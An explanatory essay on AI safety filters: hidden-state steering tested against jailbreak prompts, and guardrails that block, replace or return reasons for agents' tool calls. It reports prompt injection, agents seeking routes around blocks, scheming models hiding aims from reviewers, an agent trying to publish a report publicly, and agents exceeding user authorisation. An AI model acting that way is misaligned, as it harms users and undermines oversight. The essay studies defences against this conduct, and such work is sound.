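Here p is the state the model computed, and the bars stand for the sum of the absolute changes to its numbers. For a state outside the polytope, SaP takes 100 small steps that balance staying close to p against reducing violations of the limits, so it only approximates the nearest permitted state.

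Chen and colleagues tested SaP with nine sets of prompts meant to draw out harmful replies. The average share of prompts that succeeded fell from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral-8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% on Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely changed.

Using the same boundary to block, by writing "Sorry" whenever a state fell outside it, cut Ministral-8B's MMLU score from 63.4% to 28.5%, while moving the state left it at 63.3%. The boundary evidently raised many false alarms on ordinary questions. Small corrections have an advantage here, because a slight needless shift did far less damage than a needless refusal.

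Chen and colleagues report that SaP can cause "semantically incoherent outputs", particularly on Ministral-8B. Nonsense normally counts as harmless in these safety tests, so a low rate of harmful replies doesn't show that the model refused sensibly.

A boundary that sorts states well may still correct them badly. On Ministral-8B, an ordinary neural classifier sorted 92.9% of test cases correctly, compared with 90.8% for the polytope. But when Chen and colleagues used that classifier to steer the model, about 41% of the prompts still succeeded. One likely reason is that the corrections moved the model into states unlike those the classifier was trained on, much as a filter can push a robot arm outside its training data.

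### Why a small shift can change the meaning

Distance between hidden states is a poor guide to difference in meaning, because the model's choice of words depends much more on some directions than on others. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. The model writes "can" if the first is more than ten times the second, and "cannot" otherwise. The current state is (3, 0.29), so the model is about to write "can". A learned boundary requires the first number to be at most 2.8.

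| State | Permitted? | Distance from proposal | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0.29), the proposal | No | 0 | can |
| (2.8, 0.29) | Yes | 0.2 | cannot |
| (2, 0.19) | Yes | 1.0 | can |

The nearest permitted state differs from the proposed one by only about 7% of the proposed state's length, but it reverses the sentence's meaning. A shift five times as large would have left the word unchanged. The model then continues from "cannot", so the rest of the answer changes too.

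The designers would welcome the reversal if someone had asked for help with a crime. But if the boundary mistakenly flagged a question about whether two medicines are safe to take together, the same shift could turn correct advice into wrong advice. The filter cannot distinguish the two cases because in both it receives only a state on the wrong side of the boundary.

A boundary checked at every token has more chances to err in a long answer. If it wrongly flagged one harmless state in a hundred, independently each time, a 200-token answer would have an 87% chance of at least one needless correction. Real false alarms probably cluster in certain answers, so fewer answers would be affected, but each of those would contain more needless corrections.

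### Steering with a barrier function

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) replaces SaP's flat limits with curved ones and its 100 steps with a formula. Its system, BarrierSteer, trains four neural networks to score hidden states, positive for safe and negative for unsafe. It merges the four scores into one, b(h), that is never higher than the lowest of them, and uses b as a control barrier function.

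The "motion" here is the change from one token's hidden state to the next. Let hₜ be the current state, hₜ₋₁ the previous one, and p = hₜ − hₜ₋₁. If any of the four scores is negative, BarrierSteer solves

minimise ‖u − p‖² over u, subject to ∇b(hₜ)ᵀu + αb(hₜ) ≥ 0

and replaces hₜ with hₜ₋₁ + u. The number α sets the strength of the steering. If b(hₜ) is −2 and α is 0.1, the step must raise the score by at least 0.2, judging by the slope of b at hₜ. If α is 1, it must raise the score by 2. The formula takes 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token, compared with 191 for SaP.

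Tran and colleagues tested four models. Each cell in the table gives a percentage without steering, then with it. The second column comes from the same kind of test that Chen and colleagues used, and the third from a harder one. Refusals are the share of harmless questions the model declined to answer. General knowledge is the MMLU score, and school maths is the score on GSM8K, a set of word problems.

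| Model | Harmful replies | Harmful replies, harder test | Refusals | General knowledge | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70.0 → 53.0 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 71.9 → 71.9 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74.0 → 19.6 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.7 → 63.1 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72.0 → 1.6 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 46.5 → 46.6 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62.0 → 24.8 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 55.7 → 55.7 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

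Harmful replies almost disappeared on the standard test. Its harmful requests differed from those in the training data, so the networks had not simply memorised them. With this strict separation, SaP left 23.9% of Ministral-8B's replies harmful, compared with the 3.3% that Chen and colleagues had measured with a less strict one. The results were weaker on the harder test, especially for Gemma-2-9B, which still gave harmful replies more than half the time.

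The direction of the correction matters. On Gemma-2-9B, Tran and colleagues used the same networks as BarrierSteer to decide when to intervene but added a fixed vector each time. That left 18.2% of replies harmful, compared with 0% for BarrierSteer, so most of the benefit came from fitting the correction to the current state.

### What the steering cost

The clearest harm is on Qwen2-1.5B, where accuracy on school maths fell by almost half while accuracy on general knowledge held steady. The fall was just as large at a tenth of the strength, and about as large under SaP and under two methods that shift every state along a fixed direction. If oversized corrections were the cause, weaker steering should have done less damage. The four methods may share some other fault, perhaps in how the test software ran the modified model, so the result doesn't show that steering disturbs long chains of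 reasoning more than multiple-choice answers. Tran and colleagues don't explain the result. On Gemma-2-9B, the maths score fell by only about half a point.

Stronger steering has a cost that is easier to interpret. The next table shows Qwen2-1.5B at several strengths, again in percent.

| Strength (α) | Harmful replies | Harmful replies, harder test | Refusals | General knowledge | School maths |
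|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.9 | 62.0 | 27.6 | 55.7 | 24.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 56.8 | 28.0 | 55.7 | 13.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 24.8 | 29.4 | 55.7 | 13.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 12.7 | 60.1 | 50.2 | 12.4 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 76.9 | 37.8 | 7.3 |

On the standard test, the weakest setting already achieves nearly all of the improvement. Designers would choose a stronger setting to do better on the harder test, but at the strongest setting the model refuses about three in four harmless questions.

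No single strength suits every model. Tran and colleagues say they used a strength of 0.01 for their main results, but only the Qwen figures match that setting. The figures for the other three models match 0.1. Ministral-8B gave harmful replies 8.6% of the time at 0.01 and 0.8% at 0.1. Doubling the strength to 0.2 lowered that rate only to 0.3%, while its maths score fell from 62.6% to 10.3% and its refusals rose from 21% to 68%. Results at 0.2 varied widely between training runs, so a designer who tested only one run could easily miss the problem.

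The same caution applies to an experiment in which Tran and colleagues trained a separate barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm. Merging all of them cut harmful replies on Qwen2-1.5B from 22.8% to 0.9%. A single barrier, trained only on cyberattacks, cut harmful replies of all kinds to 3.1%. That barrier may have learned what harmful requests have in common, or it may have made the model refuse nearly everything, which would also reduce harmful replies. The experiment used a strength of 1, at which the earlier barriers made the model refuse most harmless questions, and Tran and colleagues report no refusal rate for this one.

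### A guarantee about the boundary

A positive barrier value meant that the cart on its track had not hit the wall, but in BarrierSteer it means only that networks trained on examples score a hidden state as safe. Tran and colleagues prove a result about that score and state that the result gives no worst-case guarantee about the text.

Under a local approximation, the theorem shows that each correction multiplies a violation of the learned boundary by at most e^−α. With α at 0.1, the guaranteed reduction is about 10% per step, so a corrected state can still be on the unsafe side. The proof also treats successive hidden states as one moving point. In a real model, each new state comes from a new pass through the network, which can move the state back across the boundary.

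The boundary may be in the wrong place. Tran and colleagues had an automatic classifier label whole replies, then gave every token the label of its reply, so even the greetings and commas in an unsafe reply became unsafe examples. The boundary may also not account at all for harms that are missing from the training data.

Even with a well-placed boundary, a state that the networks score as safe can still lead to harmful words, because more layers process the state after the correction. Engineers could reduce this risk with more varied training data or by also checking the finished text, but the theorem would still not cover what the text means.

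### Keeping a distance from the boundary

A barrier filter allows a state to come arbitrarily close to the boundary, where a small error in the classifier is enough to make a "safe" state unsafe. In October 2026, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, proposed a filter that keeps a fixed distance. Let c be the clearance, meaning how far a toxicity score is below the permitted limit, and let m be the margin. They define a penalty

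V(c) = log(c / (c − m))

which grows without limit as the clearance shrinks towards the margin. With a margin of 0.1, the penalty is 0.41 at a clearance of 0.3, 2.40 at 0.11 and 4.62 at 0.101. The filter makes the smallest correction that brings the penalty down towards its value at a chosen target clearance. Since the penalty stays finite, the clearance can never reach the margin.

A safety margin protects against small errors in the filter's score. If that score is never more than 0.04 away from a better classifier's, a margin of 0.1 on the filter's score guarantees a margin of at least 0.06 on the better classifier's. The margin doesn't help with harms that both classifiers miss.

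The theorem holds for an idealised language model in which the layers form a continuous flow and the filter can adjust the first token's state at every instant and by any amount. Singh and colleagues simulated a version with only two tokens, each a point on a circle. Over 150 runs, the median closest distance to the limit was 0.080 with an ordinary barrier filter and 0.340 with the new one. No run crossed the limit, but 1.3% breached the margin, possibly because the simulation applied corrections at intervals.

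The extra distance raised the typical size of the correction from 0.43 to 24.2, a factor of about 56. The simulation produced no text, so it can't show what corrections of that size would do to an answer. But in BarrierSteer's tests, stronger steering led to more refusals and lower scores. Singh and colleagues make no claims about language models in use.

### Newer and larger models

BarrierSteer tests four models, all from 2023 or 2024 and with at most about 9 billion parameters, so they are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The same correction might degrade larger models less if they represent harmful content more separately from other content. Gemma-2-9B, the largest of the four, kept its abilities best as steering grew stronger, but it was also among the most vulnerable on the harder test. Four models from different developers are too few to separate the effect of size from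 that of training.

In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) trained boundaries like SaP's to detect unsafe content in a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, with a separate boundary for each kind of harm. These boundaries classified about 95% to 99% of test cases correctly. Two flat limits were usually enough for each kind of harm, whereas SaP had used around 30 for all harms together. This suggests that the newer model separates safe and unsafe content more cleanly, and better detection should mean fewer needless corrections.

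The detection scores for Qwen3.5-9B come from test cases in the same dataset as the training examples, and Uehara and colleagues did not steer the model. On Ministral-8B, the more accurate classifier was much worse for steering, so a designer can't use these scores to predict how Qwen3.5-9B would write if a filter moved its hidden states. Tran and colleagues leave tests on frontier models to future work because the tests require access to hidden states, which developers of closed models don't share.

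## An AI agent whose next step is blocked or replaced

Many companies build agents on closed models, whose hidden states they can't correct, so they check what the agent is about to do instead. The agent acts by calling tools, which are outside programs that can delete a file, send an email or place an order. Developers usually call the safety filter around the agent a guardrail.

Here the proposed action is the tool call the agent is about to make, and the executed action is whatever happens instead. The safe set contains the situations from which the agent can still avoid harm. The intent is what the user wanted from the whole task.

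### Blocking one step of a plan

A guardrail that can only allow or block leaves an agent two options, making the proposed call or doing nothing. When the guardrail rejects the call, doing nothing is the only permitted action left and therefore the nearest one, so blocking is a projection onto "do nothing". Doing nothing can be dangerous halfway through a plan, as it is in a moving car.

Suppose a user tells an agent to copy a folder of photos to a backup drive and then delete the originals. A guardrail forbids writing outside the user's folder, so it blocks the copy. It allows the deletion because that is inside the folder and the user explicitly asked for it.

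| Copy | Deletion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Executed | Executed | Photos on the backup drive, as intended |
| Executed | Blocked | Two sets of photos |
| Blocked | Blocked | No change |
| Blocked | Executed | Photos lost |

The guardrail blocks only the copy because blocking the deletion too would change a second step of the plan. The deletion then runs without the copy, which is the only combination that destroys anything. The trading filter failed in the same way when it cut the purchases and left the sales alone. The guardrail checks each step separately, but the deletion is acceptable only if the copy exists.

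A careful agent would detect that the copy had failed and keep the originals. The photos are lost only if the guardrail checks each step separately and the agent continues without confirming that the copy worked.

### Plans that lost a step

Agents sometimes carry on after a step fails. In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, a coding agent from Google, to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the command to create the subfolder failed, but the agent didn't detect this and tried to move the files there anyway, overwriting all but one of them. Moving a file to a missing folder can rename the file to the folder's name, which would explain why each move replaced the file before it. No guardrail caused this failure, but the later moves would have been just as destructive if one had blocked the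 first command.

Some dependencies are harder to spot. One task in *InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that maintain computer systems, is to repair a damaged database. If the agent opens the database before backing up the evidence, the database may automatically remove pages needed for the repair. Opening a database looks harmless, so a guardrail could easily block the backup but allow the agent to open the database.

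A missing step does less damage when the later steps can't run without it. In the medical tasks in *LEANGUARD* (2026), a guardrail with formally verified rules denied the patient's registration in every harmless case. Most of the later calls then failed because the patient had not been registered. The agent couldn't do its job, but those calls couldn't do any harm either. But a deletion that should follow a copy doesn't depend on it, so the deletion runs even if the copy never happened.

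A block can also come too late. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) lists eight ways in which the outside effects of a plan can become inconsistent. In one example, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Each booking fits the budget, but together they exceed it by €100. The agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. If a guardrail had blocked the hotel booking, the user would have been left with the same useless ticket.

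To avoid this, a guardrail would need to know which steps the agent can undo. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools offered through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Many have standard labels, but these give only rough hints, and the standard can't fully express any of the properties needed to prevent the eight failures. There is also little research on undoing an agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

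### Checking the plan before it takes effect

A system can hold back irreversible steps instead of judging each step as it comes. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds outside effects, such as emails, until the system has checked the whole task. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) also holds back irreversible effects, and if the task fails, it undoes the reversible ones where possible. In the photo example, the deletion would wait until the end, when a check of the whole task could find that the copy was missing.

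A simpler version works for shell commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the guardrail around Claude Code, the company's coding agent, treats a chain of commands joined with && as one action. The shell runs each later command in the chain only if the one before it succeeded. If an agent joined the copy and the deletion this way, the guardrail would allow both or neither, and a failed copy would stop the deletion.

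Some tasks can't wait for a final check. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent that negotiates for a user and must send an offer to find out how the other side will respond. For such tasks, the best available protection may be to repair the consequences after acting.

### A cart that has to fit a budget

A correction that replaces an action can also fail if it considers only one step. Suppose a shopping cart holds five items at $4 and five at $12, totaling $80. The budget is $50, and the agent can remove at most five items before checkout. A rule that makes the smallest change to the total at each step removes all five $4 items and ends at $60, still over budget. Removing three $12 items would have brought the total to $44.

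| $4 items removed so far | Cart total | Removals left | Lowest total still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $80 | 5 | $20 |
| 1 | $76 | 4 | $28 |
| 2 | $72 | 3 | $36 |
| 3 | $68 | 2 | $44 |
| 4 | $64 | 1 | $52 |
| 5 | $60 | 0 | $60 |

The fourth removal makes failure certain, although it lowers the total just as the first three did. Only the last column reveals the difference.

A rule that minimised the value removed over the whole plan would take out two $12 items and two $4 items, worth $32, and leave the cart at $48, so making a small change isn't the mistake here. A guardrail with access to the last column could also let the agent remove three $4 items, then replace its last two proposals with the removal of $12 items, which would leave the cart at $44.

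### A guardrail that learns from outcomes

Pandya and colleagues built ReGuard, a guardrail that uses a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, and learns to estimate something like that last column. Like the racing filter, it learns a safety value for each possible action, but it works from a text description of the situation.

During training, a simulator carries out the actions and returns the results, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or how far a shopping cart is under budget. The guardrail adjusts its estimates to match. It then uses those estimates to replace any proposal it predicts will end in failure with the action it rates safest.

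The substitute therefore depends on the danger and not on what the agent proposed. In the example above, a rule that maximizes the margin would remove all five $12 items and leave $20 worth of goods, even if the shopper cared most about one of the expensive ones. For driving, Pandya and colleagues also trained the guardrail to reach the end of the track, which is part of the designers' goal, but the action it chooses may still not resemble the agent's proposal.

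In the driving test, a simulated car moves past two round obstacles at constant speed and cannot stop. At each step, the driver chooses left, right or straight on. The table shows how often the car reached the end when each recovery rule controlled it for the whole run, with no agent to correct. In the remaining runs, the car crashed, left the track or ran out of time.

| Recovery rule | Reached the end | Failed |
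|---|---|---|
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on single steps, judged by a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| Trained on single steps, judged by a controller with exact positions | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| The controller with exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no special training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The third row suggests that the gap between 77.3% and 44.4% comes from poor judgements rather than from judging one step at a time. Single-step training worked slightly better than ReGuard when the judgements were good. The language model's judgements were poor, probably because it could not predict where each turn would lead. Good judgements were available here only because the researchers had already solved the driving problem using exact positions. Few real tasks allow that, so it is useful that learning from outcomes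 does not need a judge.

Pandya and colleagues then put guardrails around three language models that drove the car. ReGuard gave the highest success rate with all three. A guardrail that could only stop had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it raised an alarm, whereas a real car would have kept moving. This guardrail's success rate was no higher than that of the unguarded models.

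Adding a good recovery rule to that guardrail barely helped. It had learned to recognise actions that cause an immediate crash, so by the time it intervened, the car often could no longer avoid one. A guardrail has to intervene while its fallback can still work, so ReGuard learns when to intervene and how to recover together.

### Where the outcome-trained guardrail is weak

ReGuard overestimates its ability to recover. It detected only 56% of the proposed actions that led to situations its recovery rule couldn't handle, so it can let the car into danger and then fail to get it out. It almost never flagged an action when the rule could handle the result, which means it interferes little with safe driving.

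The shopping test is too small to show much. It used eight starting carts, and ReGuard brought seven under budget. The same small model without the training brought five under budget, while GPT-4o managed seven with no training for the task. In the one case that Pandya and colleagues illustrate, ReGuard and GPT-4o removed the same five items, with GPT-4o removing the most expensive first.

The method also needs a simulator that reliably detects harm. Simulating the consequences of a badly worded email to a customer is much harder than simulating obstacles or prices. Each guardrail also learns only one fixed safety rule. *DreamGuard* (2026), a newer guardrail, also predicts where an action will lead, but it can only pass, hold or block the action and does not determine what should happen instead.

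### Returning the reason to the agent

The guardrail can also return the reason it blocked an action and let the agent propose another. An agent that is told why it can't write to the backup drive might ask the user for another location before it deletes anything. The agent has more information about the task than the guardrail does, so its own revision may preserve more of the user's intent than a substitute chosen by the guardrail.

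*OSGuard*, the benchmark for agents that work through a computer's screen, tested this on 45 tasks with harmless instructions. In one, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, and the browser holds other history that the agent should keep. When the guardrail blocked a proposal, the agent could revise it up to twice. If the guardrail blocked the second revision too, the run ended.

| | Without guardrail | With guardrail |
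|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 (62.2%) | 28 (62.2%) |
| Completed unsafely | 17 (37.8%) | 15 (33.3%) |
| Ended after repeated blocks | – | 2 (4.4%) |

The guardrail made one unsafe run safe and halted another, but it also halted a run that had previously succeeded. Detection seems to have been the main problem. The guardrail model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, correctly classified 79.9% of actions in a separate test, but only half of those from tasks with hidden hazards like these. *OSGuard* can't show how well agents revise their actions, because the guardrail rarely flags the right problem.

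*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent processes. Such a task is partly legitimate and partly harmful, so blocking all of it also blocks what the user wanted. The paper's guardrail checks the agent's plan before each tool call and returns one of three decisions: proceed, update or refuse. If the decision is "update", the guardrail adds an explanation and the agent rewrites its plan, up to three times. About 93% of these cases needed only one revision.

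The table gives averages over four agents and two kinds of injection. The middle row uses the same procedure with the guardrail model before its special training.

| | Attack succeeded | User's task completed | Agent refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 74.5% | 28.5% | 5.3% |
| Untrained guardrail model | 5.5% | 26.4% | 56.9% |
| Trained guardrail model | 10.4% | 68.6% | 20.4% |

The untrained model stopped more attacks, but the agents refused over half the tasks. Training made the guardrail request revisions more often, which let about twice as many attacks through but more than doubled the number of completed tasks. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm an attack can do.

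These results are compatible with those from *OSGuard*. An injected instruction is often clearly unrelated to the user's request, and Sun and colleagues tested their guardrail on the same types of attack they trained it on. In the YouTube task, the danger comes from what else is in the browser, and nothing in the instruction points to it.

Agents may also need help choosing the next step. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, studied tasks in which a tool stops responding and the agent can't tell whether the tool has already acted, for example by creating an invoice. Trying again might bill the customer twice, while stopping might leave the work undone. The models received either the evidence alone or the evidence and a planner's recommendation for the next action, and the same shield checked every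 action in both cases. With the evidence alone, they safely completed 9 of 58 tasks. With the planner's recommendations as well, they completed 30 and made fewer proposals.

However, the planner had a list of every way the fault could unfold, which real services don't supply. A blocked call never ran, so it is easier to recover from than a call that timed out, which may have run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that retrying is safe only if the first attempt had no effect or repeating it does no harm.

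### What each response assumes about the agent

Blocking a call stops even an uncooperative agent from executing it. But an agent that stays active can look for another route to the same result, which is how a nearest unblocked strategy arises. Substituting a safe action also works against an uncooperative agent, provided the guardrail detects the danger in time. An agent that wanted to cause harm could exploit ReGuard by choosing actions from which the guardrail overestimates its chance of recovering.

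Returning a reason relies most on the agent's good faith, because a hostile agent can use the explanation to learn what the guardrail blocks rather than to meet the objection. Anthropic therefore returns each denial to Claude with an instruction to respect the boundary in good faith and not look for a way around it. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the program hands the decision to the user. If no user is present, it ends the process, which again leaves the plan stopped halfway.

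OpenAI's *Auto-review* gives the company's coding agent, Codex, a similar instruction to find a substantially safer path or ask the user. Cursor, which makes a code editor, also returns an explanation with each block. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) warn that their system does not protect against a scheming model, one that strategically hides its aims. Such a model could write requests that look harmless, or do damage where it needs no approval.

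*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a case inside the company in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The guardrail blocked the attempt. Claude was probably trying in good faith to complete the task, but its alternative was far more dangerous than the step that had failed. A guardrail that gives reasons for blocking a step therefore has to check every revision as strictly as the original proposal.

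### Tests on newer models

The agents in these experiments are well behind those of late 2026. Pandya and colleagues used Llama 3 models as drivers, the agent in *OSGuard* was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the strongest agents Sun and colleagues tested were GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer agents may notice failed steps more often and write better revisions, so the older completion rates are a poor guide to theirs.

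More recent figures come mostly from companies that use guardrails in their own products. In April 2026, Trębacz and colleagues gave a typical breakdown of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within an area where the agent needs no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. The agent continued by a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

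In March, Anthropic reported that its guardrail had missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses the company examined, the guardrail had detected the danger but misinterpreted the user's intent. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes as permission to overwrite their history. An overeager agent makes the same mistake of reading more permission into a request than the user gave.

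By August, Anthropic had compared the guardrail with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one dangerous command among routine requests for approval. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the guardrail stopped 89%. Trajectory Labs ran a separate evaluation of prompt injection for Anthropic, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with the guardrail on. Only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the guardrail could make little difference. OpenAI's reviewer made more difference for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, cutting the success rate of attacks from 19.0% to 5.8%.

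Both companies measured how many dangerous actions their guardrails caught, and OpenAI also counted how often the agent found another route. Neither measured the state of the user's files or accounts after a denial, so the figures don't show how often a current agent would delete the photos after a guardrail blocked the copy.
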